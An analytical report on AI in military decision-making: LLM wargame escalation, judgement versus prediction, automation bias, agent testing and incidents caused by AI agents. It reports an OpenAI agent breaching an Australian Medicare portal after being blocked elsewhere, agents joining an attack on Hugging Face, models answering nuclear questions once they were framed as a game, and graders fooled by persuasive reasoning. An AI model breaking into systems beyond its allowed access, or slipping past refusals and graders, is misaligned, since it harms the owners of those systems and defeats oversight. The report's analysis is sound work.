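The models' answers depended more on which state they were advising than on the wording. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Because states have different nuclear doctrines, Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences a bias. But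 if states A and B bought the same model, it might advise them differently about the same incident.

### Why the results differ

Payne counted the games in which an action occurred at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it will do so at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games. An 8 per cent chance of making a nuclear threat on each turn would produce at least one threat in 74 per cent of games, and a 23 per cent chance would produce at least one in 98 per cent. The difference in counting could therefore explain much of the nuclear signalling in the tournament. It cannot explain tactical nuclear use in 64 to 86 per cent of games, so something about the game itself must have made the models more aggressive.

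One possibility is that each escalation changes the situation the model faces at its next choice. A model answering a single question responds to a crisis that somebody else has created, whereas a model in a game also responds to the results of its own earlier choices. In Drinkall's 90 simulations with three older models, the average civilian harm the models accepted rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns. The models may have become more tolerant of harm, or the war may have left them with harsher choices.

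The reward for escalation, which won territory in the tournament, is probably more important. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked models single questions about three crises, one of them in both English and French. The models could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. All three options had the same average payoff, but escalation was the riskiest. The models escalated in only 13 of 965 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both this study and the tournament, so newer models alone cannot explain the difference.

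Even in the calmer study, small changes in framing and language affected the models' choices. In the English version of a border dispute, models matched the opponent in 75 per cent of answers when they read about possible losses, and in 32 per cent when they read about possible gains. Twelve of the 13 choices to escalate came from the French version of this dispute, and none came from the English version.

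*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests the effect of language more directly, using nine models and a fictional contest over a resource called "oranium". Only one side has nuclear weapons, and it wins the game if it launches them. All versions have the same history up to the final decision, so only the language differs. Jensen and colleagues cite its finding that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. However, the game makes a strike unusually attractive because the other side cannot retaliate.

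In the same experiment, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Games can therefore show researchers choices that a refusal would hide, but they may also encourage models to play to win. Refusal is also an unreliable safeguard, because the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark rarely refused, even when advising real states.

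Real states also have commitments that invented ones lack. In a small sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, a pledge that Payne's fictional leaders had not made.

Finally, a short list of options can hide the advice a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to escalation questions. Across all topics, most of the alternatives the models wrote combined the listed options or added conditions, for example diplomacy with pressure held in reserve. Only one of the 40 alternatives included a nuclear element.

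### Reducing escalation by changing the set-up

If set-up matters this much, users might be able to make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter tried this with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in an eight-nation version of the 2024 game. They first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to nearly zero. This reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent.

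Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Instructing the model to write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28 per cent, and instructing it to write down ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57 per cent. The model took roughly six nuclear actions in ten simulations without these changes, and none with the de-escalation instruction.

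Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment with one small model is too limited to support that conclusion. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so they cannot tell prudent restraint from giving in. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost all four of its games against the others, which suggests that this distinction matters. The instructions also did not stop the crisis from getting worse, since the escalation score on the last day was more than half of what it was without them.

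The tournament also casts doubt on whether reflection reliably prevents escalation. Payne's models had to assess the situation and the risk of miscalculation before every move, and they often described the danger accurately. Claude once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and then threatened a strategic attack on the same turn. Asking a model for ways to de-escalate may work better than asking for an assessment, because it changes the model's goal as well as how much it thinks. A commander could give the same instruction, but would have to decide when restraint stops serving the country's interests.

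Lowering the temperature also has a drawback, because it makes a model's usual answer more repeatable whether that answer is good or bad. A model that recommends a blockade in three out of five runs at high temperature might recommend one every time at low temperature, and the officer would no longer see that the choice was close.

### What would count as evidence about real advisers

None of these experiments measured what officers do after reading a model's advice. A more useful test would give two groups of officers the same incident in the strait, such as the loss of one vessel to an unexplained shot. One group would have the language model their service intends to use, with its actual instructions, documents and tools, and the other would have the usual staff. Researchers could then compare the two groups' orders. If the model recommended a missile strike in 20 per cent of runs but officers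 always rejected that advice, this tendency would matter less than if they accepted it half the time.

The officers would also need the option to ask for more information, consult an ally or make an offer that depended on the other side's reply. The other side should be able to accept such an offer, which Payne's rules did not allow. To separate the effects of time pressure and stakes, organisers could run four versions of the incident, one for each combination of deadline or no deadline and threat or no threat to the state's survival.

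Past crises would make poor test questions, because a model has probably learned from its training data how they ended. Records from military exercises would be more informative, provided they included every answer the model gave, not just the one the staff used. Exercises would not reproduce the fear of a real war or its effects on people and institutions, but they could show whether the model's recommendations changed when an officer rephrased or repeated a question.

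### One adviser or several

These experiments give little direct evidence on whether advice should come from one centre or from many sources. Rivera's eight agents led eight different nations, Payne's tournament had one leader per side, and the benchmark used one adviser at a time. None compares a single model with a committee, or a hierarchy with independent agents, inside one government. Such comparisons exist for office-type tasks, but those tasks involve no adversary or risk of war.

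Because a model's answers vary between runs, the chance of an attack depends on how those answers are combined. Suppose a model recommends an attack in 20 per cent of runs on a particular question. If A's headquarters asks it five times and follows the majority, the result will be a recommendation to attack only 6 per cent of the time. If A instead has five command posts, each with its own copy of the same model and the authority to order an attack, and officers follow the advice, the chance that at least one post attacks is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

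Voting helps only when most runs give the better answer. If the model recommends an attack in 60 per cent of runs, a majority vote among five copies will recommend one 68 per cent of the time. Adding copies averages out the randomness but does not remove the model's tendency, just as voting among sensors cannot remove an error they all share.

A committee of different models might do better, since Jensen and colleagues found that escalation answers differed significantly in 27 of the 28 pairs of models. But models that recommend nuclear threats at different rates can still make mistakes on the same questions. For example, all but one of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues have published every answer, so other researchers could calculate how often a majority of the eight would have recommended a nuclear threat, and in which scenarios.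 That would test voting, but not a discussion in which one model persuades the others.

Testing a hierarchy would require new games. In Payne's tournament, for example, a second model could review each action and be allowed to make it less escalatory but never more. Twenty-one games would be too few to tell whether this helped. Researchers would need about 60 games with the reviewer and 60 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in tactical nuclear use from 86 to 64 per cent of games. They would also have to change the scoring so that a side could gain something by stepping back, because otherwise the reviewer would just make its own side lose.

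## The limits of AI in strategic judgement

One model can review another's moves and make them milder, but somebody still has to decide how much risk of war a given amount of territory is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, distinguish that decision from forecasting and conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

### Prediction and judgement

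An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), divides a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, so it includes recognising a ship in an image as well as forecasting a storm. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth.

Machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the value of the data and judgement needed to make and use predictions. A headquarters that can get 1,000 forecasts a day still has to choose which questions to ask and decide what to do about the answers.

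How much a machine can take over depends on the task. Logistics usually has plentiful data and agreed aims, so software does it well, but strategy and command have neither. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but involve difficult judgements, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people and machines to share the work. Automation is most dangerous when the aim is clear but the data are poor, because a machine acting on a bad prediction may hit the wrong target. Goldfarb and Lindsay think good data and agreed aims are seldom both available in war.

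### A supply schedule and a blockade

Suppose A has to keep its 100 vessels fuelled. Each vessel logs its fuel daily, which produces 36,500 records a year. A's officers agree to keep every tank at least 30 per cent full with as few tanker trips as possible. A program can forecast consumption, plan the trips and check its forecasts against the next day's logs. Once the officers have judged how much reserve is enough, the software applies that judgement thousands of times.

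B then blockades an island port that A supplies. A can send a convoy through or wait and negotiate. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) presents an economic model of a similar choice. In the model, a safe action always has the same payoff, a risky action's payoff depends on the state of the world, and working out the payoffs takes effort.

Suppose A's foreign minister values a successful convoy at 10, a war at −100 and waiting at −5. If B fights with probability p, sending the convoy has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, so she should send it only if p is below about 14 per cent. The defence minister agrees about the convoy and the war, but thinks waiting would ruin A's credibility, so he values waiting at −40. He should send the convoy if p is below about 45 per cent.

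The ministers would still disagree if the forecast were 30 per cent, however accurate it was, but they would agree if it were 5 per cent. Better prediction can therefore end some arguments about policy, but it cannot show which minister is right about how bad it would be to wait.

A would also struggle to make the forecast. Suppose historians find 30 comparable blockades, and the blockading state fought in 12 of them. Even if these were a random sample of similar cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of fighting would run from about 25 to 58 per cent. The foreign minister would wait at any probability in that range, but the defence minister's threshold falls within it. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 370 blockades.

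The supply task can also become harder. If B sinks two tankers, last year's records are no longer a guide to future routes. If there is then too little fuel for every vessel, someone has to decide whether to supply the patrols or the convoy.

### The institutions behind automation

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that businesses have good data and agreed aims partly because institutions supply them. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and bills because it has standardised maps and records of earlier trips, courts enforce its contracts, and its customers accept its payment system. In war, no higher authority enforces rules on the two sides, and both have reasons to lie about their strength. Lindsay adds that a war usually begins because at least one side has misjudged the other's power or interests, so its outbreak is evidence that prediction has failed.

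He checks whether war meets eight conditions that economist Erik Brynjolfsson and computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks suited to machine learning. A's two tasks meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Planning fuel deliveries | Answering the blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Yes | No |
| Many past examples | Yes | No |
| Clear goals and feedback | Yes, within a day | Disputed, perhaps for years |
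| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Mostly | No |
| No need for a detailed explanation | Usually | No |
| Tolerance for error | Yes, while reserves last | Very little |
| Little change over time | In peacetime | No |
| No physical skill needed | Yes | Yes |

Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could make its battle-management software trustworthy. The software would have to tell Soviet warheads from decoys without knowing the characteristics of either, and the Soviet Union could change some of those characteristics on the day of the attack. Programmers normally made military software reliable by correcting it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90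 minutes would leave no time for corrections. Two automated fleets that had never fought each other would have the same problem.

Armed forces also have their own institutions, such as doctrine, standard reports and staff procedures. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, including supply, personnel and some intelligence work. The claim's weakness is that people can easily explain any success afterwards by saying the task must have been well institutionalised. A fair test would rate how institutionalised each task is before anyone tried to automate it.

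### The argument against recent systems

Targeting has changed faster than sceptics expected. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system with 20 people and performed comparably to an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

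This partly supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, since Maven speeds up prediction and commanders still decide. It fits less well with their expectation that automation moves human work elsewhere without reducing it. The comparison may leave out people who maintain the data and software, but there would have to be a great many of them to make up the difference. Lindsay's 2023 remark that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away also looks more doubtful, although a process that takes minutes still leaves time for a human decision.

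AI agents blur the boundary between prediction and judgement. Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent coordinating several levels of command reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. Deciding which task matters more is a judgement, and the agent makes it even if no commander meant to delegate it. Language models can also rank the options in a simulated crisis, as the wargames showed. Machines can therefore make judgements, but arguably nothing in the data makes their ranking of outcomes the right one for A.

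Forecasting tournaments provide the best counter-evidence on prediction, because their questions include politics and war, where data are often poor. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, a public tournament, an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares forecasters by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101. The models had been improving steadily, so the superforecasters' lead may not have lasted.

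A forecaster this good would be valuable to A, but tournament questions are easier to learn from than the blockade. Organisers choose questions with a clear answer and a closing date, and B is not trying to fool the entrants. A also needs to forecast both what B will do if the convoy sails and what B will do if it stays in port. The convoy can do only one of these, so nobody can ever score the other forecast.

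### Limits that may go and limits that may stay

Better models could remove several of the weaknesses that Lindsay listed in 2023. Language models can already read more reports than any staff, follow long chains of reasoning and explain their recommendations, though these explanations may not match how the models reached their answers. Their forecasts will probably improve further. The obstacles below do not depend mainly on the quality of the model.

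AI models have few past crises to learn from. A better model can learn more from 30 blockades, and it can draw on thousands of smaller disputes, as a historian would. Simulations can supply more examples, but they repeat their designers' assumptions about how B behaves. Human leaders face the same shortage, since few manage more than one or two serious crises. The shortage is therefore a reason to distrust any claimed success rate in crises, but it is not a reason to prefer human judgement to AI.

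Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to respond to good prediction by changing the problem. If A's software is good at tracking warships, B could enforce the blockade with fishing boats. It could also feed false data to A's sensors, or move the dispute somewhere A's software has never operated. People are easy to deceive too, but if B obtains the model that A uses, it can rehearse a deception thousands of times before trying it, which it cannot do with A's ministers.

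*Contested aims.* A model could help the two ministers by showing that they disagree only about how much harm waiting would do, and by estimating how past delays affected other states' reputations. Their remaining disagreement is about what A should value, and allies may value something different from either minister.

Commanders must justify their decisions to superiors and sometimes to a court martial. Nobody can court-martial a program or vote it out of office. This limits the legitimacy of a program's decisions, even if they are better than any general's. Having a person sign off on a recommendation does little to solve this problem if that person could not have understood it. Goldfarb and Lindsay also warn that "everyone is responsible, and no one is" when judgement is spread across many people and systems.

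### Tired and frightened leaders

This section has so far compared AI with a calm, well-informed person, but leaders in a crisis lose sleep, fear for their countries and may cling to their first explanation. A model does not tire, and it can argue against a leader's view without the career risk that a human adviser would face.

Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case in which people performed worse than their equipment. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The press reports described earlier support only the narrower claim that Aegis held correct flight data. Either way, a simple program that announced that the aircraft was climbing might have prevented the shootdown.

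The case for machines is strongest for this kind of correction, where a frightened person has misread an existing measurement. It is weaker for the blockade. Fear can distort the foreign minister's estimate of whether B will fight, but it may also be a reasonable response to how terrible a war would be. A program that removed the influence of fear from both her estimate and her weighing of the consequences might make the estimate more accurate but lead to a worse decision.

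Leaders under pressure are also badly placed to notice a faulty model. An article in Just Security cites a warning by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo that simplified models can draw attention to indicators that fit a dataset but mislead in the real world. It adds that decision-makers in a crisis have neither the time nor the inclination to check. Ministers could agree in calmer times on numerical values for war, delay and retreat, and consult them in a crisis. They should not make these values binding, because the Furtherance instructions showed how badly leaders can choose in advance.

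### Experiments on automation bias

A human in the loop offers little protection if that person shows automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the largest military experiment on the subject. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden.

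In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst. This source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. If half the advice was right, it would have contradicted the first answer about half the time, so people would have given way in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements. When the adviser was an AI system, the predicted rate of changing was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with some, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those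 who got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. However, they measured how often people changed their answers, which includes cases where people were right to switch to correct advice. Better evidence that more knowledge helps comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Their accuracy with AI advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

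In their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and after adjustment for differences such as skill in practice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

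The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion by including many rounds in which a participant had already given the same answer as the AI and had nothing to change. The trial totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and about half of that advice was right, so taken literally the figures would mean that participants refused correct advice about nine times in ten.

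The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the study cannot prove this because they also volunteered, had more background in AI and took the survey three years after the civilians. The task tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a system gives no alert.

At first sight, a human in the loop would catch most wrong recommendations. If A's targeting software made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were wrong, an officer who followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did would let four of the 50 through. One who followed it as often as the civilians did would let nine through.

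But A's officers would work under worse conditions. About half the advice in the experiment was wrong, whereas a good targeting system might be wrong once in 1,000 recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. The participants could also look at the aircraft themselves, while an officer who sees only the software's account of a target has nothing to check it against.

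Standing procedures can also cause failures. If they require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, even a well-trained officer may approve a bad recommendation by following them. Tests of individuals would miss this, so Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams.

### Why a passed test may not predict behaviour in the field

Officers can judge how far to trust a system only if tests show how it will behave. In their August 2026 review of 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues sort the eight assumptions that AI agents weaken into four groups.

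| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's inputs, actions and connections in advance | It chooses its own sources and finds new ways to combine its tools |
| Stability | Repeated tests measure the same system with the same aim | It stores memories, and its priorities shift during a mission |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Its subagents each produce a sound plan, but the plans conflict |
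| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It works faster than the operator can follow |

In one of the review's examples, an agent that moves military units between tasks first proposes to transfer a maintenance unit. It then proposes to move the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers who treat both as "unit reassignments" might sample only the first, find it acceptable and never see the second.

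In another example, an agent keeps track of the ships in an area while officers change shifts. It passes on its inferences along with observations without marking which is which. Its behaviour now depends on memories that did not exist during testing, but the software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step plan without a mistake only 82 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent (0.99²⁰). In practice, an early mistake changes what the agent does next, so testers cannot work out the success rate of a plan from tests of single steps. They have to test whole sequences of actions, and there are far more possible sequences than single steps.

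Testers can use another language model to grade these sequences. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An agent could therefore pass because it described a bad plan persuasively.

Richard and colleagues infer most of the problems in their review from how agents work and ran no experiments of their own, so the review does not show that tested agents fail in the field. Its 240 practices come from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, so it could miss better methods in classified programmes. Keeping a human in the loop assumes that operators can supervise the agents, but Richard and colleagues leave that assessment to later research because it requires studies of human operators.

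One useful measurement would be how often operators reject AI recommendations, and why. A high approval rate could mean that the system is excellent or that operators have stopped checking. If an exercise secretly included some bad recommendations, the share of them that operators rejected would help to show which.

### Where to spend human judgement

If people who can judge both the crisis and the machine are scarce, A has to decide where to put them. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this depends on whether officers can state in advance exactly what to do in each situation. If they can, a few people at the top can make the judgement once and machines can apply it everywhere. If the right choice depends on local details, the people who see those details need to judge each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second situation to be more common in war, which would require even junior personnel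 to understand the politics of a dispute and the weaknesses of their software.

In the strait, the fuel schedule is best set centrally because one rule covers every vessel. The centre should also decide how to respond to the blockade, because that decision arises once, commits the whole state and depends on aims that only the government has authority to settle. Letting 20 officers decide would not add any useful local knowledge.

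Approaching boats are harder. Suppose each of A's 100 vessels meets one boat an hour whose intentions are unclear, and an officer needs five minutes to assess each boat properly. One officer can assess 12 an hour, so A needs nine officers. If headquarters has only three, they can assess 36 boats, and the other 64 must wait or get only a glance. If rules written in advance can safely settle 80 of the 100 cases, two officers can handle the rest.

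These two officers could work at headquarters or at forward posts. At headquarters, they would treat similar boats alike, which would make A's conduct easier for B to read. At forward posts, they might know that a group of boats fishes there every morning, while A's software could mistake the boats for an attack. A could keep the decision at headquarters if communication links are good, and have forward officers report when a rule no longer fits. If B may cut the links, the forward officer needs the authority to withhold fire as well as the knowledge to see why it should be withheld.

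Spreading judgement also creates problems for the government. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that it gives more people a veto over each decision, which can lead to paralysis or let services pursue their own interests. A could limit the damage by letting forward officers stop an attack but not start one, much as on the aircraft carrier. It would also need many more trained officers. If training explains why the West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, A can train more officers to judge well, but this would take years and would have to start before the blockade.

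## Incidents caused by AI agents outside military command

A's forward officers answer to A's government however much authority they hold, but most AI agents do not, because companies, universities and private individuals run them for their own purposes. An agent that breaks into another state's computers can start a dispute even if no government ordered the break-in.

### From an intrusion to a dispute

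Suppose an insurance company in A asks an AI agent to estimate the cost of shipping through the strait. B's port authority publishes some of the figures and withholds others. Without anyone's approval, the agent gets past the server's access controls and copies the withheld files to complete its estimate. The files include records of fuel deliveries to B's navy.

B first has to notice the intrusion and then work out who was responsible (attribution). The trail leads to a rented server in a third country. The server's operator has thousands of customers and may want a court order before naming one. Next, B has to reach someone who can stop the agent. The insurer can cancel the task, the software firm that supplied the agent can switch it off, and the developer of the underlying model can withdraw access, but B may not know which to call. Finally, B needs an explanation it can believe, and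 nobody can give one until someone has read the agent's logs.

Each step takes longer when there are many owners. One large developer can search the records of all its agents for a single pattern, but 100 small owners would each have to search their own, and some keep no records. If B questions possible owners one at a time and each takes two days to check its records, B will find the right one after six days on average if there are five candidates, and after 101 days if there are 100. Asking them all at once is faster, but B must then wait for the slowest reply, and an owner without records cannot honestly rule itself out.

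Denials are also hard to interpret. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A's government or a private agent was responsible, and every company in A denies it. If companies would find their own agent's intrusion nine times out of ten, B should be 91 per cent sure that the government did it. If they would find it only three times out of ten, B should be 59 per cent sure. Good record-keeping therefore helps A only if the company's search succeeds, because after a failed search the company's reputation for good records makes A's government look guiltier.

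A has a partial legal defence. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled. A could truthfully deny doing any of these things, but B would have no way to check.

### The Medicare portal

A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how long these steps can take even between allies. In an internal test, OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and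 found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password.

The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026), the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names.

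| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days |
| Discovery to notice | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Notice to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Notice to the prime minister's office | from 10 September | 9 days |

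OpenAI, not the victim, discovered the breach. It did so in a review that followed a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American AI company, in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Attribution is often the hardest step, but it took Australia no time because OpenAI identified itself as the agents' owner.

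OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the weeks between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed an inbox for tips from the public, which Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. These were ordinary office decisions rather than a cover-up, so other companies could easily make them too.

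The official account also changed. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's dealings with three other websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The tabled documents describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three, the Institute of Health and Welfare's website. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. American officials also had to correct their first account of the Vincennes shootdown.

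At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the company now monitored models in training in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI cut its delay in reporting breaches from months to days within weeks of deciding to. But it decided to do so after a public scandal, and the evidence for the improvement comes from the company.

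On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the reviewers recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI incidents, although some headlines announced it as decided. The reviewers also suggested legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and asked officials to explore a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and promised a regulator that could impose penalties, under a bill planned for 2027. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged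 that reporting was still at their discretion.

### The same delay between adversaries

Australia learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so a similar delay between adversaries could outlast a crisis.

Suppose B had found the intrusion at its port authority on the tenth day, during the blockade. A's government would have asked its companies, none of which had noticed anything, and honestly told B that no one in A was involved. When the developer admitted on the 83rd day that its agent was responsible, B would have learned that the denial was false, but not whether A's government had lied or had not known. A reporting law would help A only if companies could detect their own incidents quickly.

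B would also interpret the details differently from Australia. A spy preparing to sabotage a server might well create a small test file to see whether it would accept changes. Australia could believe the innocent explanation because the agent's owner was a company in an allied country, the portal held statistics, and the company offered to share its evidence. In B's case, the server would hold the fuel records of a navy that might soon have to fight.

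The developer might not tell B at all, because a full explanation would reveal how its agent got in. A's government might forbid that disclosure or want to keep the access for itself. Albanese could complain directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but B's leader would probably have to go through A's government, whose word was already in doubt.

Even so, the incident would probably not lead to war. States spy on one another's networks constantly and usually tolerate it, so B would probably treat the copied shipping records as ordinary espionage. The danger would be much greater if the agent had disabled something B needed for its defence, or if A's fleet had happened to move on the same day.

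### NotPetya and the time attribution takes

The Medicare agent kept to a handful of websites, but software can spread much further once nobody controls it, as NotPetya did. Russian military intelligence released this cyber weapon against Ukraine on 27 June 2017, through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used. The code then copied itself from one computer to the next without further orders. It showed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data by paying.

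NotPetya could spread from one infected office in Ukraine to the rest of a multinational company's network. The Danish shipping company Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, Andy Greenberg's 2018 Wired article, puts the losses at up to $300 million for Maersk, $870 million for the drug maker Merck and $400 million for a European subsidiary of FedEx. The White House estimated the total at $10 billion. NotPetya also spread to Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

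Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within four days. The British and American governments did so publicly on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. American intelligence had reportedly reached its conclusion by November 2017, so some of the delay came from deciding what to say publicly. Russia denied responsibility.

No government responded to NotPetya with force. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018 and charged six Russian officers in 2020. Slow attribution may have helped keep the response mild, because anger fades and a government cannot easily retaliate against an unknown attacker. The long delay between adversaries described above would be more dangerous, because B would have a suspect from the first day and would be waiting only for evidence to clear that suspect.

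NotPetya followed fixed rules and could not distinguish a Ukrainian ministry from a Danish shipping line. An AI agent might recognise that it had left its target's network and stop. But if it were blocked, it might also look for another way in, as the Medicare agent did when a website blocked it.

Evidence that an attack used AI does not show who ran it. In late November 2026 a cyberattack disabled Britain's pensions and benefits systems for several days. Three days after it began, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity showed the attackers had used AI tools, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattack on UK pensions system ‘enabled using AI,’ says Burnham*. Deschide.md's *Atacul cibernetic de la Departamentul Muncă și Pensii din Marea Britanie* reported that investigators had not yet said who was behind it. A criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service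 and a company with a badly supervised agent could all produce attacks that fast.

### Automated cyber defence

Fast attacks push defenders towards automation. A typical system records activity on a network, compares it with normal behaviour or known attacks, and scores how suspicious it looks. If the score passes a set threshold, the system acts without waiting for an analyst. It might block an internet address, cancel a stolen password, disconnect an infected computer or patch faulty software.

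Even these internal measures can do damage. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, warns that badly designed AI defences can open new routes for attackers if they have too much access, rely on untrusted inputs or act without adequate safeguards. For instance, an attacker could imitate suspicious traffic from a hospital so that the defence cuts the hospital off. The agency still wants defenders to move faster, and in *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* it advises boards to accept a higher risk of brief outages in online services while staff fix vulnerabilities. Accepting that risk is sensible for a public website, which can come back an hour later, but not for an air-defence network.

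A counter-attack may hit a hacked computer in a third country even if the defender first traces the attack part of the way back. Suppose an attacker in country A takes over a university's computer in country C, uses it to take over a clinic's computer in country D, and attacks country B from there. B's software detects only the clinic's address. If it strikes back automatically, it disables the clinic's computer, in a country that has no part in the dispute. If it first traces the attack back one step, it disables the university's computer instead, and the attacker can still abandon both machines and continue.

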